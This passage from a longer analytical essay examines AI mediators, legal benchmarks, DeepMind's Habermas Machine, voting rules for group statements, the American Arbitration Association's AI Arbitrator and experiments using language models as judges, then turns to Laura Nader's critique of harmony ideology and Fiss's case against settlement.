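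The higher score doesn't measure whether Mrs Qiu received what she was legally entitled to. She began by demanding all her medical costs and ended by accepting part of them, which the measure counts as progress from denial to acceptance. If Li was liable for the whole bill, she lost money by accepting less. The measure's lowest state includes "persistent insistence on own views", whether or not those views are correct.

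The mediators' 11 categories of strategy, most of them from Chinese training manuals, include explaining the law and avoiding it. In one example, a mediator cites work-injury regulations to show that an injury counts as work-related. In another, a mediator tells someone that a young couple's arguments are normal and that there is no need to dwell on who is right. Avoiding the question of who is right may suit a quarrel over housework, but it would be a poor way to handle a claim for unpaid wages.

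### How much of the law the mediators named

AgentMediation includes one test of legal knowledge. It measures recall, the share of the legal provisions listed by experts for a dispute that the mediator also named in its proposal. With DeepSeek-V3 as the mediator, recall was 30% without a search tool and 36% with one that supplied ten provisions. The experts listed 3.4 provisions per dispute on average, so the mediator typically named about one of them.

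The researchers tested seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025. Without the search tool, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus named 28% to 30% of the provisions, GLM-4-Flash 17%, GPT-4o mini 6% and Llama 3.1 70B 3%. With the tool, the four best models reached 35% or 36%, which suggests that the tool often failed to find the right provisions. A search system in *AppellateGen* (2026), a test based on Chinese appeal cases, found 76% of the relevant provisions in its top ten results, so better tools exist, at least for that task.

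A mediator that misses a provision may misjudge what someone is owed. In the deposit dispute, a mediator that overlooked the rule on ordinary wear could propose too large a deduction. Recall also doesn't penalize false citations, so a mediator that named every correct article and invented two more would get a perfect score. *CLaw* (2025), a test of models' knowledge of Chinese statutes, describes cases in which DeepSeek-R1 mixed up articles, changed their legal meaning or cited provisions that don't exist. A party without a lawyer would have trouble noticing such errors.

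But a mediator can propose the right result without citing the legal article that supports it. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) measured citations and results separately in *ChJGBench*. They gave newer models the facts of real Chinese cases and had them write the court's reasoning and decision. For citing the right provisions in civil cases, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.595 out of 1, GPT-5.4 0.465, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.442 and DeepSeek-R1 0.232. Wrong citations lower these scores as well as missing ones, so they are not directly comparable with AgentMediation's recall.

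The same models were better at predicting the result. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.828 for whether the court upheld the claims fully, partly or not at all, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.782 despite its poor citations. For the amount owed, Hu and colleagues used this formula:

*Score = 1 − |predicted amount − court's amount| ÷ the larger of the two*

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.758, the score for predicting 7,580 yuan when the court ordered 10,000. The sheep farmer could have used an estimate like this to see if 30,000 yuan was far too low. However, the models were given the court's findings of fact, which a mediator rarely has. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models in legal consultations over several turns. GPT-5.5 was the best of 26 models on Chinese law, scoring 0.612 out of 1 for resolving the case.

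Legal accuracy also depends on what else a model is told to achieve. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose team included several of AgentMediation's researchers, simulated civil trials with language models and scored the judgments against those of real courts. On 30 cases, the average score fell from 5.47 to 5.09 when the judge could not search for statutes, and to 4.89 when its instructions stressed closing cases efficiently. The score also fell to 4.91 when the researchers strengthened the defendant's side, and rose to 5.82 when they strengthened the plaintiff's.

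The sample is small, and Kimi-K2.5 both played the judge and scored the judgments. If the result holds for mediators, developers who add a good legal search tool and then instruct the system to settle cases quickly could lose more accuracy from the instruction than they gain from the tool.

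## The Habermas Machine and consensus in groups

The mediators in the jersey dispute and the Chinese simulations dealt with people who had claims against one another. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is instead meant to draft a statement that the members of a small group will endorse on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the machine with more than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree.

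### From five opinions to one statement

Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion. A language model turns the opinions into 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates. The system then uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs, to combine the predicted rankings. If one candidate would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, it wins.

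The system repeats this to produce several winners. The members themselves rank these, and the same rule picks the group's favourite. Each member then writes a private critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to draft new statements, the members rank those, and then they choose between the original favourite and the revised winner. One question takes about 15 minutes. The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of critiques.

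As in shuttle mediation, the group's members never talk to each other. The system can't check facts, so a group with ill-informed opinions may get an ill-informed statement.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The drafting model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model learned from their rankings. This training favored statements that people would endorse. It did not directly reward a statement for being true or for respecting anyone's legal rights.

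### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. These mediators had some training in writing group statements and earned a bonus when the group preferred theirs, but they were not professionals. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Neither mediator received critiques, so this result covers only the first draft.

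The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The raters' scores for the two sets of statements did not differ significantly on whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

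In three further experiments, with 1,692 people, group members critiqued the first statement and then saw a revised one. They preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it only because it came last, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements, some of which ignored the critiques. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

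The researchers also asked members whether they agreed with a position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the session. They measured division within a group as follows:

*Group agreement = difference between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree*

Group agreement rose by about eight points on average after mediation. On this scale, a group that splits three to two scores 20 points and one that splits four to one scores 60, so the rise is roughly what would happen if one person joined the majority in every fifth group. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Group agreement did not change among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. Groups also seemed to converge when they preferred a human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation rather than from AI.

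When a group began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Opinions therefore moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

### How much weight the minority received

Tessler and colleagues also measured how far the statements reflected minority opinions. They used a program that converts text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they converted one sentence that agreed with the position and one that disagreed, drew a line between the two, and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then estimated which weighted average of the members' opinions best predicted where the group's statement fell on the line, and added up the weights of the minority's opinions.

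On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

To see how large this shift is, suppose that full disagreement is 0 on the line and full agreement is 1. The majority's opinions average 0.8 and the minority's 0.2:

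*First statement: (0.71 × 0.8) + (0.29 × 0.2) = 0.626*

*Revised statement: (0.64 × 0.8) + (0.36 × 0.2) = 0.584*

The revised statement is closer to the minority's view than the first draft was, but still much closer to the majority's. The correction may also depend on the minority's critiques, so someone who is tired, or who finds it hard to explain what is wrong with a draft, might not get that correction.

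The measure is rough. An opinion's place on the line correlated at 0.64 with the writer's own rating of the position, so it captures much of what people think but misses a lot. A single line between yes and no also can't represent the conditions or exceptions someone wants. And because 0.36 is an average over many groups, the minority in any one group may have had much less influence.

Even a heavily weighted opinion may change nothing for the person who holds it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, imagines 200 people discussing urban transport, 12 of whom want better access for disabled passengers. The draft statement mentions "inclusive design" but leaves out their main demand, vehicles that wheelchair users can board. A policy on rental deposits could likewise acknowledge that some tenants object to paying for repainting, which might bring the text closer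 to their opinions, and still charge them just as much.

Other systems represent minority views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries consistently under-represented minority views. Those models summarised in one step, without rankings or critiques from the people concerned. Developers can also design a system to favour the majority. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) prompts the model to write a consensus view while "respecting the decision of the majority".

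### Whether deliberation should aim at consensus

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), the moral philosopher Alessandro Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. As Zaghouani recounts the argument, Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as a goal towards which deliberation should be steered. For example, people who agree to hear each other out and to answer reasons with reasons can have a good discussion and still disagree at the end. Volpe also argues that people lose their autonomy in a discussion if they cannot contest how others represent their views.

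The Habermas Machine partly addresses this last concern, because members can criticise a statement and vote against it. But they can't see which opinions led to which sentences, and they choose only among texts that the system wrote to win their approval. A draft that describes a real conflict of values could lose to a vaguer one that offends nobody. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of what they still disagree about.

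Some theories of argument treat consensus as the goal, and *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?*, a paper on the philosophy of argumentation, explains why. People have to align their beliefs to act together, and if exchanging reasons brings them closer to the truth, it should also bring them closer to each other. The 2024 experiments offer little support for this explanation. People who read each other's opinions, which typically included reasons, did not converge, while those who worked on a shared statement did. The researchers did not test whether anyone moved closer to the truth.

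Volpe's objection is strongest when a group doesn't need to decide anything. But even residents who need a single policy on deposits could argue openly, take a vote and record who disagreed, without a text designed to bring them together.

### What the designers expect AI mediation to improve

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the system's designers, starts from a problem described by the political scientist James Fishkin: it is hard to include many people, treat them equally and have them think carefully all at once. A national vote includes everyone but involves little discussion, while a citizens' assembly allows careful discussion among a few.

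The designers are most hopeful about including more people. A thousand residents could split into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. However, the experiments only tested groups of up to five. The designers warn that with large groups, a system that seeks endorsement may produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check a summary of 1,000 opinions.

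On equality, the designers point out that the voting rule is easy to inspect and change. It also uses rankings rather than strength of feeling, so members gain less by exaggerating how much they care than they would under a score like the joint points in the refund experiment. They could still misstate their opinions to influence the result. The model that predicts rankings may also misinterpret people who write in non-standard English, so their votes may not reflect their preferences. The designers suggest showing members their predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes.

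Better information could improve the discussion. The original system did not supply facts, whereas citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts. An AI could provide balanced evidence or help people put their views into words, but it could also steer them in the process.

The designers say the system's statements should serve as proposals that people can revise or reject. They also note that resolving a conflict may depend on trust and empathy, which people have little chance to build if they never meet. The 2024 paper listed contract negotiation and conflict resolution among the possible uses. The later paper suggests that in negotiations over a shared text, AI might handle only an early phase and leave the high-stakes details to existing methods.

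### A guaranteed power to block statements

The minority weight of 0.36 is something the researchers observed, and no rule in the system guarantees it. The Schulze method lets a bare majority override everyone else. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose replacing it with a rule based on the proportional veto core, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets some of the members block a statement together if the following is true:

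*Share of the drafts that all of them prefer to the statement > 1 − their share of the group*

A larger coalition therefore needs fewer drafts that it likes better. Suppose that three landlords and two tenants are writing a policy on who pays for repainting when a tenant leaves. They have three drafts:

| Draft | Landlords' ranking | Tenants' ranking | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant pays the full cost | First | Third | Tenants (67% > 60%) |
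| Tenant pays half | Second | Second | Nobody |
| Tenant pays nothing | Third | First | Landlords (67% > 40%) |

The Schulze method selects the draft in which the tenant pays the full cost, because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But the tenants are 40% of the group, so they can block any draft if they both prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. They prefer two of the three drafts, or 67%, to paying in full, so they can block that one. The landlords can block the draft in which the tenant pays nothing. Neither side can block the middle draft, since each prefers only one other draft to it.

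The power to block depends on which drafts are available. Chooi and colleagues describe a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If members see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method in effect treats them as a single candidate, so the insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto rule, a minority of 2% could block it, because they prefer the other 99% of the drafts. But if the model wrote mostly insults, the minority would have much less protection. Members could therefore trust the result only if they accepted the source of the drafts as fair.

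The researchers tested several voting rules on simulated people with varied backgrounds and political views. For each topic, 100 simulated voters ranked 100 statements, but each rule used only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers then calculated how far the blocking threshold would have to rise to stop any coalition of the 100 voters from blocking the winner, so zero is the best score. On abortion, the veto rule averaged 0.0008, the Schulze method 0.0108 and a statement picked at random 0.0609. The Schulze method thus usually came close to satisfying the veto rule, though nothing guaranteed this.

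An OpenAI model that wrote its own consensus statement from the 20 drafts also did well on abortion, scoring 0.0055 (lower is better). When all the voters were conservatives, its score rose to 0.2313, worse than picking at random (0.1751), while the veto rule stayed at 0.0013. The researchers had expected a model trained to suit the general population to do poorly with a group that leans one way. A language model supplied all the preferences, so the test can't show whether real minorities would feel better represented.

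A veto also can't protect an opinion that never enters the process, as can happen when an AI agent writes a standard opinion in place of its user's unusual one. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents write opinions and rank statements for absent users, and the Schulze method still picks the winner. The agents' opinions were more alike when they worked from stored notes about their users than when they first interviewed the users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

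### Public questions and private debts

When a group discusses the voting age, no member owes another anything, and existing law doesn't settle what the law should become. It therefore makes sense to count everyone's opinion equally and to give minorities some influence over the result. If most people endorse a proposal after a fair discussion, that is a good reason to adopt it.

If one person owes another money, the number of people on each side is irrelevant. Suppose the lease in the repainting example already makes the landlord pay for ordinary wear, so a departing tenant owes nothing for repainting worn walls, whoever is in the group. The veto rule would still select the middle draft, which charges the tenant half the cost. With four landlords and one tenant, it would select the draft that charges the full cost. To block that draft, the tenant would have to prefer more than 80% of the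 drafts to it, and prefers only 67%, while the landlords could block both of the others.

The rule does no better with two people. In the dispute over the $1,200 deposit, suppose the three drafts would give the tenant back nothing, $600 or the full amount. The tenant can block the first draft and the landlord can block the last, so the outcome is $600 whether or not the tenant damaged the flat. If the drafts would instead give back nothing, $300 or $600, the outcome is $300. Whoever writes the drafts can therefore shift the outcome, just as the landlord could by opening with an offer of nothing.

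A tenant can still settle the dispute by accepting $600, because the claim is theirs to give up. A group's endorsement is different because the other members can approve a loss that falls on one person. Residents and landlords could reasonably use the Habermas Machine to draft a deposit policy for future leases, as long as the policy is legal, but it could not determine what a tenant who has already moved out is owed.

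## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

An arbitrator can decide how much of a deposit a landlord must return, unlike a group voting on statements. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit founded in 1926, launched the AI Arbitrator, which drafts decisions for a human arbitrator to review and sign. It handles construction and commercial disputes, not rental deposits. It is meant to apply the contract and the law to the evidence, whereas the AI mediators described so far looked for terms that people would accept.

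### From documents to an award

At first the system took only two-party construction disputes without a hearing, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, the written decisions of past arbitrators. In April 2026 the law firm Dechert still described the expansion to other disputes as a plan. By early December the association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, also listed commercial cases, again limited to two parties and documents only.

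Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant describes the dispute, names the sum or other remedy they want, and pays $2,500. The respondent then has ten business days to agree to the process. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the fee, and the case goes through ordinary arbitration if the contract already sends it to the association. If the respondent agrees, the claimant has ten business days to submit arguments, evidence and legal authorities, the respondent has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten to reply.

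The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check that the summaries are accurate. It also writes a timeline and a summary of the whole case, which the parties can comment on. After that, only the human arbitrator sees the AI's work. The AI lists the key issues, analyses each one and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can correct it at every step and may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The arbitrator must normally issue the award within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments.

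If the deposit dispute went through this process, the tenant could correct a summary that called worn carpet "torn". But if the AI then misread the lease as charging tenants for wear, the tenant could not object, because the parties never see the analysis or the draft. The tenant would discover the mistake in the final award, when the arbitrator can fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

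The association stresses that a human always decides the case, but under its rules both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* mentions that the EU labels AI in the administration of justice "high-risk", and points out that how well human review protects the parties depends on how closely the arbitrator studies the case itself. An arbitrator who starts from a fluent draft may look for reasons to keep it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for relying too much on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious errors such as invented cases.

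### Reported savings and use

The association advertises that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. It attributes similar figures to "early results", but it had already published them in October 2025, before the launch, in a one-page description of the AI Arbitrator. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), a news item written with the help of AI, reports that the system was working on its first official case in March 2026.

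In early December the product page still did not report the number of cases, how often arbitrators changed the drafts, or how the awards compared with those that arbitrators wrote unaided. The advertised savings, even if accurate, are not evidence that the awards are right.

Testing against past settlements wouldn't resolve that either. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, a blogger describes prompting a language model to estimate the possible results of a trial, weight them by probability and suggest a settlement. In all 12 disputes, the suggestion came within 10% of the actual settlement. The blogger had refined the prompts beforehand, perhaps on the same disputes. And if a party had settled for too little out of fear or lack of money, a model that matched the settlement would have proposed too little as well.

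### Experiments with models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-4o on an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal is against a military officer's conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Some versions include a precedent for upholding the conviction, and others include a precedent for reversing it. The officer either regrets the violence and later works for reconciliation, or mocks the tribunal. The designers meant this difference to be legally irrelevant.

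When the precedent supported the conviction and the officer was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the students upheld it 91% of the time and the judges 40%. Across all versions, the officer's character made no significant difference to GPT-4o's decisions, but the judges treated the unsympathetic officer significantly more harshly. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning that it follows only legal sources.

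The label slightly overstates how closely GPT-4o followed precedent. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them, but it also upheld about 76% when the precedent called for reversal. Those decisions weren't necessarily wrong, because the precedent was persuasive and not binding, but the researchers suspect a bias towards upholding lower courts.

Researchers also told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o mentioned the officer's remorse but dismissed it, and its decisions no longer varied with the precedent. A developer who uses an instruction like this to soften a rule-following system could make it follow rules less closely without making it more merciful.

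*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary case, a car accident that 61 federal judges had considered. A driver has badly injured a friend, whose pain, scarring and other non-economic losses come to $750,000. Nebraska law allows the full amount, but Kansas law, as the case materials present it, caps it at $250,000. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends live in the other. A court in a third state must choose which law applies.

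If that court is in Wyoming, it must follow a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. If it is in South Dakota, it must follow a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to mean the state where both friends lived. The researchers also varied which friend seemed more deserving, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. They ran each of the eight versions 25 times with GPT-5, then repeated the experiment with other models.

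| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Neither the judges nor any of the models significantly favoured the more deserving friend. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of cases although the law required it in 46%. GPT-4.1 was wrong in half the cases. It got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, probably because it always chose the state where the friends lived.

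Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened, and they think it allows more than one answer. The judges' true score may therefore be higher than 52%, and GPT-5's perfect score partly reflects its agreement with the designers' reading. The law on deposits contains both rules, such as a deadline for returning the money, and standards, such as "ordinary wear". Two careful arbitrators could disagree about whether the same carpet shows only ordinary wear.

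Both experiments gave the models settled facts, so they tested only how the models apply the law, not how they weigh conflicting evidence. Posner and Saran also cite a 2025 study in which older models, including GPT-4o, often gave different answers to the same legal question, with some models doing so on up to half of the questions. GPT-5's 200 consistent decisions are encouraging, but they all come from variations on one case.

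### What deciding by entitlement gains and loses

An arbitrator's reasons can be useful after the dispute is over. A landlord who reads that the lease covers burns but not worn carpet knows what to charge the next tenant for. If the landlord and tenant had settled on $600, neither would have learned this. But the association's awards contain only brief reasons, and the association keeps them confidential, so other landlords and tenants can't learn from them.

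Deciding by entitlement also means that two tenants who burn identical worktops under identical leases pay the same, even if one negotiates confidently and the other needs cash by Friday. This is close to what people hope for from AI. In the research that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review, people who prefer algorithms in legal settings value their consistency, accuracy and impartiality, while they value humans for empathy and the chance to be heard. But confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the association's system treats like cases alike.

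Stubbornness also pays less. Suppose that the burn costs $200 to repair, so the landlord owes the tenant $1,000 of the $1,200 deposit. The tenant asks for all of it, and a mediator proposes the midpoint between the two positions:

*Landlord offers $1,000: (1,200 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = $1,100*

*Landlord offers nothing: (1,200 + 0) ÷ 2 = $600*

Refusing to offer anything saves the landlord $500, but an arbitrator who finds $200 of damage orders the landlord to return $1,000 whether or not the landlord makes an offer. In the dead-sheep dispute, the corn's owner paid less by repeatedly claiming to be unable to afford more. That claim would not have rebutted a finding of fault. The landlord could still gain by inflating the repair bill, so a system that decides what each side is entitled to has to be good at testing evidence.

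The main loss is the chance for joint gains, where a trade leaves both parties better off. The AI Arbitrator works from written claims and evidence, and nobody asks the parties why they want what they want, so it would miss a trade such as painting in exchange for a quick refund. An award also wouldn't normally include an apology or the withdrawal of a bad review. If a builder and a supplier expect to work together again, a ruling that one of them broke the contract may make that harder.

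The law may also be unfair. In the accident case, Kansas's cap on damages leaves the injured friend with a third of her assessed losses, and GPT-5 applied Kansas law every time the designers' reading required it. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the original experiment. Legal realists, who hold that judges do and often should look beyond formal rules, would see the reluctant judges as helping the law to improve. But the Kansas court struck down the cap openly and gave its reasons. If a judge avoids a cap by quietly choosing another state's law, the cap remains, and the next victim's award depends on which judge hears the case.

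Parties can recover some of the joint gains by negotiating before the decision. The association's rules encourage them to try mediation and let them agree to pause a case for up to 30 days at any time before the award. They can also agree at the outset that the award will be advisory, in which case neither can use it as evidence elsewhere. An advisory award resembles the opinion that the mediator gave in Goldberg's coal-industry procedure if talks failed.

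According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a party who wants a forecast before negotiating can use the association's Resolution Simulator, which applies the same kind of analysis to that party's submission alone. The forecast might help a tenant recognise a poor offer. However, a forecast based on one side's account will probably be too optimistic, and two parties who each expect to win have less reason to settle.

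### Contracts, records and the stronger party

A system that follows the rules can still favour the stronger party, because that party often wrote them. A landlord's standard lease may require tenants to pay for professional cleaning, report every defect within three days and accept the landlord's inventory as correct. Most tenants sign such terms without negotiating. An arbitrator who enforces the lease as written is enforcing choices the landlord made years before the dispute.

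The landlord probably also has better evidence, such as dated photographs, invoices and copies of every email, while the tenant may have only a few pictures on a lost phone. Under the association's rules, the AI and the human arbitrator consider only what the parties submit, and the case goes ahead even if the respondent submits nothing. There is no hearing, so a tenant who writes badly cannot explain in person, although checking the AI's summary may reveal a misunderstanding. If businesses with many cases won past awards through better preparation, a model that learned from those awards can also carry their advantage into new cases.

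The $2,500 filing fee can exclude the weaker party. It is more than twice the tenant's deposit. An award can make the loser bear the costs, but a tenant who needs the deposit for the next flat is unlikely to have the fee up front. The association aims the system at businesses, which may find $2,500 cheap, so these savings are weak evidence that consumers could afford it.

Defenders of rights-based decisions can reply that the law doesn't always enforce what the stronger party wrote. Some rights can't be waived, so a clause that charges a tenant for ordinary wear may be void even if the tenant signed it. Courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. And if the law requires the landlord to prove the damage, missing photographs weaken the landlord's case. These protections help only if the decision-maker applies them when the tenant doesn't know to ask, and a model trained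 on disputes between construction companies may have had few examples of that in its training data.

In mediation, the landlord still has the lease and the photographs, and can also more easily hold out. An arbitrator at least removes the reward for holding out. Whether this outweighs the landlord's advantage in records probably depends on the dispute. A tenant with a clear legal right and a few good photographs has more to gain from a ruling than one whose case rests on an unrecorded conversation.

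Posner and Saran's experiments can't settle the matter, because they varied how sympathetic a person seemed but not who had drafted a contract or kept the evidence. Researchers could give a model the same deposit dispute several times, leaving out the tenant's photographs in one version and the landlord's in another, and measure how far the award moves from the correct sum. They could also let the model ask for missing evidence. A landlord who has move-in photographs but submits only the move-out ones would then have to produce the rest or explain why not.

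## A Zapotec village court and the case against harmony

The arbitration association's process ends in a ruling whether or not the parties agree. In *Controlling Processes* (1997), the anthropologist Laura Nader describes village officials in the mountains of southern Mexico who could punish people but put most of their effort into getting them to agree. She did fieldwork there between 1957 and 1969, mainly in the Zapotec village of Talea, and concluded that its people used harmony to protect themselves from the state. She later argued that powerful groups in the United States used harmony to keep weaker people from claiming their rights.

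### How the village officials made a balance

Talea had about 2,000 people and three officials who heard disputes. *History, Power, Ideology, and Culture* (Just 1992) reviews Nader's book on the village, *Harmony Ideology* (1990), and describes how cases moved between the officials. The presidente, who ran the town government, and the síndico, who oversaw the police, settled most cases. The rest went to the alcalde, who was often more a small-town philosopher than a legal expert. Anyone still dissatisfied could go to the state's district court in Villa Alta, a day's hard travel away. To help keep order, the village police chose their successors each year from among the worst troublemakers.

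Villagers were "highly litigious" in these courts, according to French (2005) in *Personal Encounters with the Work of Laura Nader*. They complained most often about property, such as land, water, inheritance and the division of crops, then about family matters and violence. Most plaintiffs had a continuing relationship with the person they accused, through marriage, a contract or shared property.

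A Western court narrows a case to the legally relevant facts. *Harmony, Law, and Anthropology* (Levine, 1991) explains that the officials in Talea broadened it instead. They listened to gossip and already knew whether a man drank or had hit his wife. They called their aim "making a balance", which meant reconciling the parties in a way that would last.

The court usually made a balance by ruling against one party, not by splitting the difference. Defendants pleaded guilty in nine out of ten cases and almost always lost. Nader attributes this to defendants' knowledge that the officials had heard the whole story, and to plaintiffs' bringing only cases they could win. The loser paid a fine or restitution, or received a stern order to make peace. In one adultery case, the presidente told the parties, "You will recognize your blame and will pay the punishment", and promised to find a way for them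 to return to their homes.

Reconciliation could still leave someone without a remedy. In a dispute between a husband, his pregnant wife and her mother-in-law, the presidente pleaded for calm and an amicable settlement. He said he could not grant a separation, which only the civil registry in Villa Alta could do. A wife who wanted to leave her husband would therefore have had to take the matter out of the village, which the officials tried hard to prevent.

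### Harmony as a defence against the state

Nader distinguishes harmony, meaning peaceful relations, from harmony ideology, the belief that agreement is good and disputing is harmful. People can hold this belief while suing each other constantly. The villagers liked to repeat a Spanish proverb, "A bad agreement is better than a good fight", and applied it especially to fights that outsiders might hear about.

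The villagers had practical reasons to settle quarrels at home. In the district court, they faced unfamiliar rules, high costs and demands for bribes, and the state could punish the village for failing to keep order. If village officials settled every quarrel themselves, the state had less reason to interfere. Nader therefore sees the village's show of unity as a political strategy.

Nader also thinks the ideology came from outside the village. The Spanish crown and its missionaries probably introduced it to pacify the people they had conquered, and the Zapotec later used it to keep the Mexican state at a distance. Nader cites a parallel from the legal historian Martin Chanock, who found that missionaries in what are now Zambia and Malawi had helped create the conciliatory "customary" law that anthropologists later recorded.

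Reviewers found the evidence for this history thin. Levine notes that the book's chapters on the village contain almost nothing about the centuries between the Spanish conquest and the early 1900s. French quotes Just's objection that Nader cannot rule out a local origin without knowing how the Zapotec settled disputes before the Spanish came. French replies that Nader wanted to show how people used an ideology that colonial forces had imposed "or at least brought out". French thereby gives up the stronger claim about origins, but Nader's account of what harmony did for the village in 1960 doesn't depend on who introduced it.

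Nader's argument depends on whether the villagers had a common interest in keeping the state out. The officials came from the local elite, only men could vote for them, and fathers or brothers often spoke for women in court. Levine suggests that the elite's power rested partly on the isolation that the village courts protected. When roads, schools, trade unions and Protestant churches arrived, ambitious young men and women were among those who looked for allies outside the village. Nader collected most of the cases just before these changes, so they may show the village when it was most united. A distant judge might have been a threat to a woman in dispute with a well-connected husband, as Nader argues, or he might have been the only judge who did not know her husband.

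### Coercive harmony in the United States

In 1976 Nader attended a conference in Minnesota at the invitation of Warren Burger, the Chief Justice of the United States. Speakers praised harmony and efficiency and proposed new forums to take cases away from the courts, including cases that grew out of the rights movements of the 1960s. Burger argued that Americans would become more civilized if they relied less on adversarial lawsuits.

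Over the following years, mediation and other out-of-court procedures spread under the name of alternative dispute resolution. Nader sees their growth as a response to the legal claims of civil rights, consumer, environmental, women's and Native American groups. Nader argues that in about 25 years the country moved from concern with justice to concern with harmony and efficiency.

Nader calls the pressure to stop disputing and join a consensus "coercive harmony". Negotiators from Washington urged Native Americans on reservations to accept nuclear waste as a win-win solution. Schools in poor city districts taught "troublemakers" to mediate disputes instead of seeking justice. In talks over international rivers, toxic poisoning became a "perception of toxic poisoning". This wording shifts the dispute from what is in the water to people's attitudes, which a mediator could try to change. Nader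 found that the stronger countries in the river disputes were the ones that preferred negotiation.

These examples make the danger plausible, but they don't show how often it occurs. Nader criticises Burger's side for relying on assertion and "almost no hard data", but her lecture doesn't compare what people received in mediation with what they would have received in court. The supporters it names also had very different aims. Some right-wing politicians feared that the rights movements would succeed, some left-wing activists hoped to improve the courts, and businesses were tired of paying lawyers. They are therefore unlikely to have shared a plan to suppress rights claims, although mediation could still have had that effect.

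Nader denies wanting to "valorize an adversarial model", and Talea shows that her position is more than a preference for lawsuits. Villagers there with little power used harmony against a stronger state, while in the American examples stronger parties urged it on weaker ones. An appeal to harmony can serve either side, so Nader's argument gives a reason to ask who is making the appeal and what the other side would lose by refusing.

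### Fiss's four objections to settlement

Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, openly defended lawsuits in *Against Settlement* (1984). American judges had just gained more authority to encourage settlement before trial. A further proposal would have made parties who rejected an offer, and then did no better in court, pay the other side's legal fees.

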